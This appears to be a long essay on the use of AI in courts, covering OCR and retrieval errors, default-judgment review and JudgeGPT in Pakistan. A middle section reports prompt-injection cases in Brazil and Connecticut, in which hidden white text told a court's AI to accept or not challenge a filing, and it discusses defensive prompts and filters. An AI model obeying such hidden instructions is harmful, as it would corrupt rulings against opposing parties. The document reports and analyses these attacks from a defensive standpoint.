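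### Simulated hearings and Estonia's "robot judge"

Some researchers also simulate the hearing, using AI agents, programs that each play a part. *Judge AI* describes work by He and colleagues (2024), who had language models conduct a court debate, look up laws and precedents, and issue a judgment. Chen, Mao and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o the facts of real cases with AI-written arguments for each side. Posner and Saran report that it predicted the outcomes accurately, and did so even more accurately when another model assessed how reliable each argument was.

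An AI advocate could help a homeowner who has no lawyer, for example by asking whether the roofer ever had a chance to make repairs. But if the email is an unreadable scan, the AI agents on both sides will argue without it. An AI judge that scores well at predicting outcomes may also have learned to repeat human judges' mistakes, and its rulings could depend on how easily one side's arguments sway it.

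Estonia is not a precedent for a machine that weighs disputed evidence, although it is often cited in these debates as having already built a machine judge. In 2019 the magazine *Wired* reported that Estonia's Ministry of Justice wanted a "robot judge" for claims under €7,000, whose decisions could be appealed to a human. The ministry denied this in a 2022 statement, *Estonia does not develop AI Judge*, saying that it had no such project or ambition. It was looking at automating procedural steps, including some in the payment-order procedure, which lets a creditor obtain an order for a debt that the debtor does not contest.

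### The three duties when nobody challenges

Suppose a court adopts the pure version. The software awards the roofer $6,000, and the ruling becomes binding after thirty days because the homeowner does not respond. No judge has acted, so the court has lost even formal control of the case. A legislature could authorise such a system, but the result would not be a judge's decision.

The input duty would pass to the parties and to whoever runs the software. The homeowner can upload the email but can't make sure that the system reads it, so someone at the court would have to check this in every case, including those that no judge will ever open.

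The judge would have to review the machine's decision only after a challenge, and perhaps only on the point raised. If the homeowner complained about the repair bill, a judge who reviewed only the bill could still miss the email.

Whether the judge still has a duty to decide a challenged case depends on the standard of review. If the judge checks only for clear error, as an appeals court does with a trial judge's findings, the software will decide the close cases. If the judge reads the evidence and decides the case afresh, the judge still has the full duty to decide it.

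Having a judge decide a challenged case afresh also takes the most time, so the system saves money only if few people ask for it. A court under pressure would be tempted to discourage challenges by charging a high fee, setting a short deadline or sending a notice that few people understand. People might then mistake the low number of challenges for satisfaction with the rulings.

### Who loses when challenges are rare

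If software decides 10,000 cases and gets 500 wrong, and one in ten of the people it wrongs brings a successful challenge, 450 wrong rulings stand. Hurried judges who got 1,000 of the same cases wrong might leave even more errors in place, since few people would appeal those rulings either. The system could therefore be more accurate overall and still be unfair to people who cannot challenge its rulings.

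People who fail to challenge a machine's ruling would often be individuals facing a business that sues often enough to know how to challenge one and when a challenge is worth the fee. A homeowner who is ill, reads the court's language poorly or assumes that the computer is right may let the deadline pass. Defendants who never answered the original claim are the least likely to challenge the result, so the accuracy of default judgments is especially important.

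Software can also make the same mistake in every similar case, as GPT-4.1 did with the Wyoming rule. Human judges would probably have disagreed, so some of the homeowners would have won. With the software, they all lose until somebody challenges the mistake. The court could then correct the program and reopen the old rulings, but it would have to find the other homeowners itself, because they hadn't asked for a review.

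## Who answers for the law and facts given to the machine

GPT-5 applied the law without a mistake, but the researchers had already settled the facts and given it every legal source it needed. In a court, someone has to do that work for each case. The parties file documents, staff scan them, a supplier provides the search software, and the judge signs a ruling that depends on all of their work.

### From a case file to an answer

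Many documents reach a court as scans or photographs, and optical character recognition (OCR) has to turn them into text before a text-based system can search them. OCR typically errs by misreading a character. Readers tend to notice a garbled word, but a misread digit produces another believable date or sum, and nothing in the output shows that it is wrong.

OCR can also get every character right and still lose the meaning. *When Good OCR Is Not Enough* (Sun, wangdexian and colleagues, 2026) describes a contract in which someone had struck out a 90-day deadline and replaced it with 60 days, and had struck out a $5,000 daily penalty and replaced it with $2,000. The OCR program dropped the strike-through lines, so the language model received the old and new figures side by side and attributed the conflict to "drafting errors" in the contract. The researchers tested ten OCR models on 570 documents,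 chosen to include many difficult ones. Where formatting carried meaning, the models averaged about 83% accuracy, but the systems that relied on their text answered only about 53% of questions correctly. For very long images, such as the receipts and phone screenshots common in small claims, the figures were lower still, at about 24% and 43%.

If a scan fails completely, or a clerk forgets to upload an exhibit, the output gives no sign of it.

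The system next splits the text into passages, often a few hundred characters long, and converts each one into a list of numbers, called a vector. Passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. It converts the question in the same way and retrieves the passages whose vectors are closest. A common measure of closeness between a question *q* and a passage *p* is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

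similarity = (*q* · *p*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*p*‖)

The score measures only resemblance, so a repealed section can score as high as the one that replaced it, and a contract between other parties can score as high as the one in dispute.

Reuter, Lingenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets*, measured how often a standard retrieval system picks the wrong document. In a collection of 362 confidentiality agreements, over 95% of the passages it retrieved came from the wrong agreement. When asked about an agreement with Evelozcity, it returned the heading of another company's agreement. The researchers then attached a one-sentence summary of the whole document to each passage, which roughly halved such mismatches across four collections. Commercial tools may do better than this simple system, and a search limited to one case's folder has fewer similar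 documents to confuse. A reader can catch the error if the output names its source.

The wrong version of a law is harder to catch because the text is genuine. In *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026), de Martim, who works at Brazil's Federal Senate, gives the example of a user asking whether the constitution protected a right to housing in 1999. An amendment added that right in 2000, but a system that searches only the current text may find it there and answer yes. A reader can see the mistake only if the output shows when each version was in force, which de Martim wants retrieval systems to do. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* points out that judges normally have to apply the version in force when the events occurred, so deleting repealed law from the collection would not help.

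A binding case that the system fails to retrieve is even harder to detect. Brazil's constitution has had the same wording on the presumption of innocence since 1988, but rulings in 1991, 2009, 2016 and 2019 alternated on whether a convicted person could be jailed before the judgment was final. A system that found the constitution and the 2016 ruling but missed the 2019 one would give a wrong answer supported by real sources.

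A better language model is only a partial remedy. *StrucChunk* (2026), a paper on legal retrieval, argues that no model can answer correctly if the system has not retrieved the relevant provision. This slightly overstates the problem, since a model's training may have covered a famous statute, though not the homeowner's email. The answer may also not show that anything is missing. *Legal-DC* (2026), which tested retrieval on legal documents, found that models without the relevant evidence may still write fluent answers from irrelevant passages.

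The prompt combines the retrieved passages with the user's request, and the typical error at this stage is a leading question. "Explain why this claim is in time" tends to produce a different answer from "Is this claim in time?" The finished text rarely includes the question, so only someone who has kept the prompt can see the slant. According to Security Affairs' *Invisible AI Prompts Trigger Court Sanctions*, Judge Walter Spader of Connecticut wrote of one litigant that "pleading after pleading is generated with the same faulty initial premise".

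Confidentiality rules can prevent a judge from including all the relevant facts in a prompt. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary tells judges in England and Wales not to enter information into a public chatbot unless that information is already public. A judge who obeys can describe a private document only in general terms, or not at all, and may leave out the detail on which the case depends. A secure tool solves this problem, but the court administration, rather than the judge, usually chooses it.

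Finally, the model writes its answer and may invent a case. This is the best-known error, but it is also one of the easiest to find, because anyone who looks up the citation can discover it.

### A claim filed 99 days too late

Suppose a wholesaler sues a café over an unpaid balance. Local law gives creditors four years from the customer's last payment, and the café's owner objects that the time has run out. The last payment was on 3 March 2021, so the wholesaler had until 3 March 2025. It filed the claim on 10 June 2025, 99 days too late. But the bank statement is a faint scan, and the system reads 2021 as 2022. Its draft reasons as follows:

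1. A creditor may sue within four years of the last payment.
2. The café made its last payment on 3 March 2022.
3. The wholesaler filed its claim on 10 June 2025, which is less than four years later.
4. The claim is therefore in time.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and every case the draft cites is real. The only mistake is the year in line 2.

If a second café really had made its last payment on 3 March 2022 in an otherwise identical case, the software would produce the same draft, and this time it would be right. Because the two drafts match word for word, nobody can tell from the text alone which one is correct. Experience would not help a judge do so, and nor would a second AI system that saw only the draft. The judge needs evidence from outside the draft, in this case the bank statement.

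A judge who compares the draft with the original statement fulfils the review duty and finds the mistake. The judge has to check the original image, because the OCR text also gives 2022. If the software's source link opens the OCR text, it will seem to confirm the wrong date.

The input duty differs from the review duty in more than timing, as a change to the facts shows. Suppose the first café did make a later payment, on 3 March 2022, but the scanner skipped the page that records it. The software takes the payment of 3 March 2021 to be the last one and rejects a valid claim. A judge who looks up that payment finds it on the statement, with the right date and amount. To discover the error, someone has to notice that the statement has four pages and the software received only three.

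Reviewing a draft means checking whether the law and the file support it, while the input duty is to check that the whole file reached the machine in readable form. A judge who reads the entire original file does both at once, but one who only follows the draft's references does only the review. Similarly, looking up every case cited in the draft does not reveal a binding case that is missing.

Missing evidence is especially dangerous because courts have rules for deciding cases with too little proof. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* warns that an AI system could apply these burden-of-proof rules wrongly. It could also apply them correctly and still reach an unjust result. If the wholesaler has to prove the later payment and the page never reaches the software, the software will correctly find no proof and rule against the wholesaler, because it cannot distinguish a lost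 page from one that never existed.

The duty to check inputs also extends beyond the single case. A scanner that misreads one bank's faint print will probably misread it again. A judge who corrects the date in the café's case has properly reviewed the input there, but the next judge will get the same mistake unless someone repairs the scanner.

### Text that only the machine can read

Some parties have begun to hide instructions to AI in filings they expect it to read. This technique, known as prompt injection, works because language models cannot reliably separate their user's instructions from the text of a document, according to CIJMG's *O Fenômeno do Prompt Oculto como Nova Modalidade de Litigância de Má-Fé* (2026). CIJMG, an advisory centre of the courts in the Brazilian state of Minas Gerais, lists white or tiny lettering, file properties and image captions as places to hide a command.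 One of its examples is a command to leave the other side's arguments out of the AI's summary.

On 12 May 2026, a week after CIJMG issued that warning, a labour court in Parauapebas, in northern Brazil, punished two lawyers for hidden text in a worker's claim for about R$842,500. The Mato Grosso branch of the Brazilian bar, OAB-MT, describes the ruling as the country's first public precedent of its kind. The text, in white letters on a white background, was a command to the court's AI not to challenge the petition, whatever its other instructions, according to the law firm Mintz's *AI Prompt Injections* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Brazilian lawyers busted for attempting to manipulate court's AI with prompt injection* reports that the court's AI flagged the text and that the lawyers were fined about $16,000. The employer had never responded to the claim, so no opposing party was there to notice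 the text.

In Connecticut, a person found text hidden in court filings to influence AI. Matthew Elliott, who was suing a medical company without a lawyer, filed a motion for default on 24 July 2026. Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings* (2026) quotes the court's account of tiny white text that directed any AI model to agree with the filing. The law firm Ifrah Law thinks this is the first confirmed attempt on an American court. According to Search Engine Journal, Judge Spader was working on paper and noticed that two filings had more white space than the rest. The instructions could not have worked because his court does not use AI to process documents, 404 Media reports. Spader still sanctioned Elliott and, according to Thomson Reuters, compared the text to an improper private communication with a judge, which the other side has no chance to answer.

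These are only the attempts that somebody noticed, so they are weak evidence of how many succeed. But they show a weakness in the rule that judges must read the underlying documents. In *Are We Reading the Same Brief?*, Schlegel wondered whether a court's systems might process one document while the judge reads another. A judge who reads every page on paper learns the true facts but may never discover that a hidden sentence has shaped the draft.

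CIJMG advises judges and their staff to ask AI only for limited tasks, such as summarizing and extracting information, and to validate everything it writes. It says the court's AI committee should consider filters that strip out hidden text, and a second AI model to check the first. Judges can fine offenders and report them to the bar and to prosecutors. The courts of the state of Acre endorsed this advice in July 2026, in CIJAC's *Adesão à Nota Técnica CIJMG Nº 19/2026* (2026).

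The defensive prompt that CIJMG offers judges is hard to reconcile with the rest of its advice. It tells the AI to ignore any commands in the file and, if it finds one, to draft a section that condemns the party and sets the fine at the legal maximum. Yet CIJMG says elsewhere that no prompt should let AI weigh facts or decide the merits, and suggests that the judge question the party before imposing that fine. The prompt also relies on the model to follow the judge's instructions over the document's, and hidden text works by getting the model to do the opposite.

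It is safer to filter filings before the model receives them. A court could, for instance, convert every filing to an image and run OCR on it, so that the software receives roughly what a person can see. This would remove most hidden white text. However, clean digital bank statements would also have to go through OCR, which could misread 2021 as 2022.

### The side with the better AI advocate

A party can also influence the machine openly, by giving it better arguments. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested how much the arguments matter. They used 15 appeals that had divided the judges, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four language models, acting as advocates, wrote 1,200 arguments of up to 300 words, covering both sides of every case. The researchers then gave the facts and one argument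 for each side to 20 AI judge set-ups, in 24,000 trials.

They assigned the advocates to sides at random. If the quality of the advocate made no difference, each would therefore win about half the time. For two advocates that meet *n* times and win *m*₁ and *m*₂ of those trials, the researchers define a judge's persuadability as

*p* = |*m*₁ − *m*₂| / 2*n*

This is 0 when the two win equally often and 0.5 when one of them always wins.

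All 20 set-ups were persuadable. The stronger advocate typically won 58% to 71% of the time, depending on the judge. The strongest advocate beat the weakest 63% to just over 90% of the time. For the six set-ups that used large commercial models, that last range works out at about 66% to 79%.

These figures do not prove that the AI judges were wrong, because a good judge should respond to a better argument, and the stronger advocate may have found a point that the other missed. Suttle and Lillis found some evidence of this. When an advocate model argued against itself, the version given a summary of the real lawyers' arguments won slightly more often in all eight comparisons. But the AI judges consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive advocate, while neither of the two law graduates who compared the arguments ranked it last. The graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of 180 pairs.

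The effect of order is harder to defend. In a follow-up with two of the advocates, the researchers swapped the order of the parties and their arguments, and between 11% and 58% of the results changed, depending on the model. For the large commercial models, the figure was 11% to 18%. The model at 58% had seemed to be one of the least persuadable, apparently because it could not distinguish strong arguments from weak ones. A court that bought the AI judge with the lowest persuadability score might therefore get one that decides close cases almost at random.

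Another follow-up resembles a case that only one side argues. Each model first decided on the facts alone, then received the facts again with an argument for the opposite result. The large commercial models changed their answer in 7% to 19% of trials, but the open models, which anyone can download, did so in 72% to 93%. Courts have good reason to prefer open models, which they can run on their own computers to keep case files private. But a court that chooses one for this reason could get a model that is more easily swayed when only one side argues.

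The Claude models changed their answers in 55% to 88% of trials when the argument came as a reply to their own earlier answer, compared with 11% to 44% when they were given the argument without that answer. GPT-5.1 was less likely to change its answer when the argument came as a reply. A judge who disputes a draft and sees the software change its answer may therefore have learned very little about who is right.

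Suttle (2026), in *Judge Dread?*, worries that persuadable AI gives an advantage to people who can afford the best advocates, human or artificial. Human courts have the same problem, and the experiment does not show whether it is worse with AI, because no human judges took part. The cases were also unusually hard and had no agreed right answer. In a simple dispute over a time limit, a capable model should be much harder to sway if it has the right date. Most of the models tested date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

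The input duty also covers arguments, since they are inputs too. Even if both parties upload every document, one may still give the software a better-argued case. A judge can partly make up for this by looking for points the weaker side failed to make.

### Dividing the duty

Supporters of the four views rarely spell out who should answer for each input, but their arguments imply roughly this division:

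| View | Judge | Staff | Parties | Supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check and sign | Answers for everything | Prepare the file under the judge's supervision | File accurate material | Answers to the court, under its contract |
| Reserved tasks | Reads the disputed documents before any draft | Scan and index | File accurate material | Provides tools that leave the choice of facts and law to the judge |
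| Records and objections | Deals with objections | Send the parties a list of what the software received | Check that list and the findings | Provides logs |
| Machine decides first | Looks at inputs only after a challenge | Check that every file arrived complete | Upload evidence and spot errors | Keeps the law current |

Making the judge answer for everything is simple and tells the parties whom to hold responsible, but it makes judges answer for things they cannot check. Lerer reports in *When Text Became a Weapon* that Galileu, the system in the Parauapebas court, came from a labour court in another region and that a national council then deployed it across several courts. A judge in Parauapebas could open the worker's petition, but could hardly test how Galileu handled invisible text. Ramos Neto, Pessoa and Albino, in *Prompt Injection em Petições e o Paradoxo da Integridade Processual*,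 treat a failure to detect hidden text as a breach of Brazil's rules on court AI. If that is right, the institution that chose and configured the system should usually answer for the breach.

Letting the parties supply the inputs works well for facts they know, but they can answer only for what they file, not for what the software does with it. The court should therefore take over responsibility for the file as soon as it is uploaded. If a defendant never appears, court staff also have to make the checks the defendant would have made.

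A human who starts from the finished draft is poorly placed to supply what is missing. Suttle quotes the American Arbitration Association's chief technology officer as saying that the idea of its AI arbitrator is "to let the AI lead" while the human's role is to "review and validate the AI's output". The association's procedure partly addresses this problem by letting the parties check the software's summaries. Without that check, the human would start from a draft like the café's, in which everything looks right.

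The collection of law is a different problem, because neither the parties nor the judge assembled it. Judges have always relied on law reports edited by other people, and this doesn't discredit their rulings. But a printed volume has the same contents for every reader, and lawyers learn what it leaves out, whereas a search tool shows a selection that changes with the wording of the question. Only the supplier can say what the collection covers, when it was last updated and how often the search misses a leading case, so a court should require those answers before buying the tool.

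A judge can then answer for the decision to rely on the tool, even without having chosen its contents. If the supplier cannot say whether the collection separates current from repealed law, the judge should use the tool only as the English guidance suggests, as a reminder of law that he or she would recognise, and confirm the final text in an authoritative source. Only the judge knows, when signing, which one or two points decide the case, such as the date of the café's last payment and the statute that sets the time limit. The judge should therefore check those points in the original sources, even if someone else already has.

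## Whether reviewers catch the machine's mistakes

Review protects the café only if someone compares the software's draft with the original bank statement, and an AI model's test scores don't show whether people do this. GPT-5 easily outscored the judges in Posner and Saran's experiment, but nobody in it had to notice that a convincing draft was wrong. The most useful evidence on whether reviewers catch such errors comes from the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, the largest trial court in the United States, where staff check debt claims for defects much like the café's.

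### What the Los Angeles court missed

Only 6% of defendants respond to debt collection claims in this court, so it often has to rule without hearing from the debtor. Its staff review as many as 30,000 requests for default judgment in such cases each year. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) estimate that the court's research attorneys spend an average of four minutes on each request. In that time they must verify more than a dozen legal requirements in a file of about 55 pages.

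The researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had granted a default judgment to a debt buyer, a company that buys unpaid debts and collects them. They worked with the court's judges and attorneys to write instructions for checking each requirement. Three law students then read each file independently, taking about 14 minutes each, and the majority's answer counted as correct.

In 4% of the cases, they found a major defect that should have prevented any judgment, such as a late claim or missing essential evidence. In 10%, the court should have awarded less because the claimant's papers were inconsistent. In 32%, the claimant should have had to correct errors before judgment. One file can have several defects, so these percentages cannot be added to get the total share of defective files.

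Worledge and colleagues estimate that the court may issue more than a thousand wrong default judgments in debt cases a year. The estimate is rough, because 4% of 188 is only seven or eight cases, and the true rate could plausibly be half or twice as high. But the court's own record is poor. About half of the audited files came from a random sample of requests for default judgment, all of which the court granted, including six with a major defect.

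People made all these mistakes without AI. A fair test of AI-assisted review therefore compares it with a hurried four-minute review, because few courts could have a judge spend an afternoon on every debtor's case.

### How the Default Assistant shows its evidence

The researchers built a Default Assistant that checks a file against seven legal requirements, most of which have several parts. One of them, the rule in the café's case, is that the claimant must state and prove the date of the last payment and sue within four years.

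The software turns the file into text with OCR and stores it page by page. For each part of a requirement, it retrieves four or ten pages, and a language model, GPT-4.1, copies out the relevant quotes and tables. A separate step then discards any that it cannot find in the file. The model then marks the requirement "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied" and writes a short explanation that cites the remaining quotes.

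In one example, the explanation gives the date of last payment as 4 December 2022 and quotes a sentence from page 2 of the complaint. The reviewer can open that page of the original PDF, usually with the passage highlighted, and make the final choice. In the café's case, a reviewer who checked the original this way could catch the misread year, but not a page the scanner had skipped.

The design responds to earlier experiments, cited by Worledge and colleagues, in which an AI system's free-form explanations made people more likely to accept wrong recommendations. Explanations that let people check the evidence themselves seem to reduce this effect.

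### The experiment with 66 law students

To test the assistant, the researchers recruited 66 law students for a four-hour session. It began with 80 minutes of training, which they had designed with a court attorney who specialises in default judgments. They then randomly divided the students into two groups. Everyone reviewed 12 files with the same checklist and a limit of ten minutes per file, but only one group saw the assistant's recommendations and quotes. Each group produced 204 reviews.

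Students with the assistant were right more often, by an average of 5.3 percentage points per requirement, a relative gain of 6.0%. They also worked 25.9% faster, saving 12.8 seconds per requirement. By these figures, a file took them a little over four minutes, compared with almost six for students working alone. An assisted review therefore takes about as long as the court's present one.

The paper reports accuracy for the students alone, the assistant alone and the two together. Per 1,000 files, its rounded figures give these numbers of wrong answers:

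| Requirement | People alone | Assistant alone | People with the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment and time limit | 220 | 130 | 120 |
| Debtor's address | 150 | 110 | 80 |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 140 | 60 | 50 |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 120 | 80 | 70 |
| Request consistent with the complaint | 100 | 70 | 90 |
| Debtor's agreement to the debt | 50 | 40 | 20 |
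| Sworn declaration | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| All seven | 810 | 510 | 440 |

The assistant alone makes 300 fewer errors than people alone, and giving a human the final say removes another 70. On the time limit, the human accounts for only 10 of the 100 errors avoided. On consistency between the request and the complaint, the human raises the number of errors from 70 to 90.

Neither difference is firm. In the experiment, they amount to about three of the 204 files on the time limit and about five on consistency, and Worledge and colleagues did not show that the team's results differed significantly from the assistant's. The answer key is uncertain by more than that, since the law students who prepared it agreed with one another on 88% of files for the time limit and 90% for consistency before a majority vote settled the rest. The study is therefore good evidence that people do better with the assistant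 than without it, but it does not show whether giving a person the final say makes the results more accurate than the assistant's alone.

### What the final say adds

A small difference between the assistant's results and the team's can hide many corrections and many new mistakes. Suppose that reviewers correct half of the assistant's mistakes on both requirements. On the time limit, they fix 65 of its 130 errors, so to end up with 120 they must also have changed 55 right answers to wrong ones. On consistency, they fix 35 of 70, so to end up with 90 they must again have spoiled 55. The reviewers overrule right answers at almost the same rate on both requirements, but they improve the result on the time limit and worsen it on consistency, because the assistant made fewer consistency mistakes for them to correct. GPT-4.1 is now an old model, and a newer one would probably make even fewer.

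An error count also treats every error as equally bad. The paper's figures on which defects people found let us separate missed defects from false alarms. On the time limit, the students working alone missed about three of 32 defective files but rejected about 42 sound ones. With the assistant, they missed one and rejected about 23. Almost all of the improvement on this requirement therefore benefited creditors with valid claims.

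On consistency, the assistance benefited debtors. The unaided students missed seven of 18 defective files and the assisted students missed one, while false alarms rose from about 13 to about 18. The total number of errors hardly changed, but a missed defect means an absent debtor pays too much, whereas a false alarm usually means someone has to look at the file again. A court that cares more about the debtor's loss would count this as one of the study's best results, even though it looks like a failure in the table. The paper does not report how many of these defects the assistant found alone.

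The students showed some automation bias. They caught most of the assistant's wrong recommendations but accepted some on files that unaided students had judged correctly. These cases were few for each requirement, and the gains from following good recommendations outweighed them. Worledge and colleagues warn that reliance could change over weeks or months of use, and are planning a year-long study with the court.

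The checklist and the extra time may have mattered more than the AI. The students rejected eight of 11 files with a major defect without the assistant and nine with it, while the court had rejected none of six. Part of the gap between the students and the court may come from the students' readiness to reject, since the unaided group also rejected 18% of the files that had no major defect. But court staff are not routinely given such a checklist and have less than half the time. Spending ten minutes on each of 30,000 requests would take 5,000 hours a year instead of 2,000. A checklist costs almost nothing, so a court could introduce one before it buys any software.

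These results apply to seven narrow questions, each with an answer in the file. A draft ruling in the roofer's case also contains judgments about whom to believe, which a reviewer can't settle by checking a highlighted quote.

### JudgeGPT in Pakistan

The largest trial with working judges took place in Pakistan's trial courts. For *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) built JudgeGPT, a chatbot that searches about 129,000 Pakistani rulings and statutes and answers with footnotes that link to its sources. They randomly assigned 1,559 judges, roughly half of the country's trial judges, to three groups:

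- 1,197 received JudgeGPT and a course on using it in judicial work, including how to verify its answers.
- 180 received JudgeGPT and a general course on law and technology.
- 182 took the general course and did not receive JudgeGPT.

The specific course greatly increased use. Judges who took it logged in about 56 more times and sent about 212 more prompts than judges who had no access. Judges with JudgeGPT and the general course logged in about 10 more times and sent about 25 more prompts than judges who had no access.

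Courts resolved more cases in 2024 in districts where more of the judges had received JudgeGPT and the specific course that March. In the median district, where about 20% of judges were in this first wave, the estimated gain was 1,848 cases a year, or 6.3% of the average district's total. The judges did not report longer hours or a heavier workload.

This figure is less secure than the size of the trial suggests. According to the plan in *Courts of Tomorrow Experimental Design* (2024), 979 judges had signed up by February 2024, and a lottery gave 487 of them access first and the other 492 access that September. The lottery did not control how many judges volunteered in each district, and districts with many keen judges may have been improving anyway. Mehmood and colleagues reply that the districts looked similar beforehand, which is reassuring but is weaker evidence than a lottery among districts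 would provide. The number of cases closed nationwide also rose by half between 2023 and 2024, so much else was changing. If all the extra cases came from the 20% of judges with JudgeGPT, each of them resolved nearly a third more cases, which seems a large effect for a chatbot. The paper's summary table also lists a maximum of 48 for the share of such judges in a district, although a share cannot exceed 1.

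Even if the 6.3% figure were reliable, it would measure only speed. John Zeleznikow, a professor of law and technology at La Trobe University, says in *Pakistani Judges Give Their Verdict on JudgeGPT* (2026) that the courts clearly dealt with more cases more quickly, but that it is less clear whether the quality of justice improved.

### What appeals and AI grades can show

Mehmood and colleagues offer evidence that quality did not suffer. Appeals in the districts averaged about 19 per 1,000 resolved cases, and this rate fell slightly as more judges had JudgeGPT, typically by less than 1% of the average.

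Appeal rates are a poor measure of errors. These figures cover only appeals heard by another judge within the same trial-court system, and about 98% of resolved cases lead to no such appeal. The researchers do not yet have data on appeals to the High Courts or on reversals, and expect that it may take years to get them. To appeal, a party has to notice or suspect a mistake and be able to pursue it. In Los Angeles, most debtors never answered the claim, so a low appeal rate there would be no guide to the defects that the audit found.

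The rate can also fall without any improvement in judging. If JudgeGPT helped judges clear more simple, uncontested cases, they would resolve more cases without adding to the number of appeals. Appeals per 1,000 cases would then drop even if the judges decided every difficult case as before.

The other evidence comes from the text of the rulings. For each judge, a language model from OpenAI compared rulings from before and after the experiment and chose the better one on clarity, presentation of the facts and legal reasoning. It chose the later ruling in about 59% of comparisons for judges with JudgeGPT and the specific course, compared with 42% for judges without access. Two Pakistani lawyers judged 90 of the pairs to check the model's choices. Excluding ties, they agreed with the model 70.6% of the time and with each other 73.0% of the time.

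So the model grades writing much as a lawyer would. But the lawyers and the model saw only the two rulings, without the case files, so they could not have marked down the $6,000 draft in the roofer's case for leaving out the email. The result is also uncertain because the 259 judges who supplied the rulings through the course may have picked their better work, and because one of the paper's tests could not rule out chance (*p* = 0.194).

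### What the judges asked for

JudgeGPT saved every prompt, so the researchers could see what judges used it for. For the average judge, about 40% of conversations included a general question about the law. Judges asked JudgeGPT to improve their own text in 17%, to write new text in 15% and to find legal sources in 12%. In about 8%, they asked what the outcome of a particular case should be.

Mehmood and colleagues also classified each conversation by purpose. They labelled about a fifth "substantive AI delegation", in which the judge supplied little beyond the facts and asked JudgeGPT to choose the outcome, produce the reasoning or write the opinion. In one example, a judge asked whether the accused in a smuggling case was entitled to bail. In a similar share of conversations, the judge had already decided the substance and wanted only the wording.

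A request to delegate is a warning sign, but it does not prove that the judge gave up the decision. The language model classified the conversations using only the judges' prompts, without JudgeGPT's answers or the rulings that followed. A judge who asked who should win may have already formed a view and wanted to test it, and another may have asked a harmless general question and pasted the answer into a ruling without reading it.

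The specific course led judges to request more summaries and more improvements to their own text, and to ask fewer general legal questions, which the course had described as especially prone to hallucination. Mehmood and colleagues regard summaries as one of the safer uses. That is reasonable if the danger is an invented case, but a summary could also leave out the homeowner's email. The average judge asked JudgeGPT to find weaknesses in an argument or a draft in only about 1.5% of conversations.

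### Tests with planted errors

The direct way to measure review is to plant known mistakes in a machine's drafts and count how many the reviewer corrects. No published experiment appears to have done this with sitting judges. The closest recent tests either involve other professions or use AI in place of the judge.

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed teachers student work with a deliberately wrong grade, telling some that a colleague had given the grade and others that an AI system had. According to Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, more than 1,300 Greek teachers took part. They corrected lenient grades at similar rates whoever they thought had given them, but they were less likely to correct a harsh grade if they thought it came from AI. Younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those who felt confident with technology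 challenged harsh AI grades least.

If judges share that pattern, courts should worry, because a wrong ruling against a debtor is a harsh error, and the judges who volunteer to test a drafting tool are likely to be those most comfortable with technology.

In the other test, reported in *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked AI ratings of teaching videos. They caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 40% of the errors where the AI had missed something and 51% of those where it had reported something that was not there, which fits the difficulty of noticing an omitted email. They also often disagreed with the AI without acting on it, which falls short of effective control. They revised 21% of their own ratings where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right, so a planted error made a revision only slightly more likely.

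*Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (2026) planted errors in lawyers' material and gave it to AI judges along with the correct record. The error reached only 111 of 3,832 rulings (2.9%), but the models may have remembered the real cases instead of checking the record. They also usually didn't mention the error. They named and rejected it in 9% of rulings with an ordinary prompt and in 25% with a prompt that stated the judge's duty. When a ruling doesn't mention the error, the parties cannot tell whether the judge rejected it or never saw it.

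AI can do some of the checking, but at present it also creates work. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, inserted citation errors into 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs. The best system, using GPT-5, found 84.4% of them. Its combined score for finding errors and avoiding false alarms was only 55.0%, which implies that about six in ten of its warnings were wrong. A judge who follows up every warning will find most of the bad citations, but so many false alarms may lead some judges to ignore the warnings altogether. Even a perfect citation checker would have passed the café's draft, because such a tool checks only citations.

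### Too much trust and too little

Concern about automation bias is much older than language models. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, traces it to research on aviation, from which it later spread to medicine. The review describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust. When later suggestions were wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

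Judges also have their own biases. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, lists studies of confirmation bias and anchoring in judges. Judges who start from a draft may look for documents that support it and stop once they find one.

People can also trust a machine too little. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, because the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and misjudged how much the predictions overlapped with what they already knew. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports that people in an online fact-checking experiment under-used the AI's predictions, yet made less effort when the AI seemed confident.

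The habits of accepting wrong drafts and changing right ones both make review worse. If a court tells its judges only that AI makes mistakes, they may correct more of the wrong drafts but also spoil more of the right ones. They need to know which of the software's answers are likely to be wrong.

### When review worked

The clearest successes came on questions that a reviewer could answer from a particular page. In Los Angeles, the assistant prevented the most errors when someone had to search a long file for a date, a balance or an address. People could confirm the answer much faster than they could find it. Worledge and colleagues also describe an experiment with 206 law students in which highlighting the relevant passages of legal complaints cut reading time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. A court should prefer software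 that sends the judge to the original page over software that only summarizes it.

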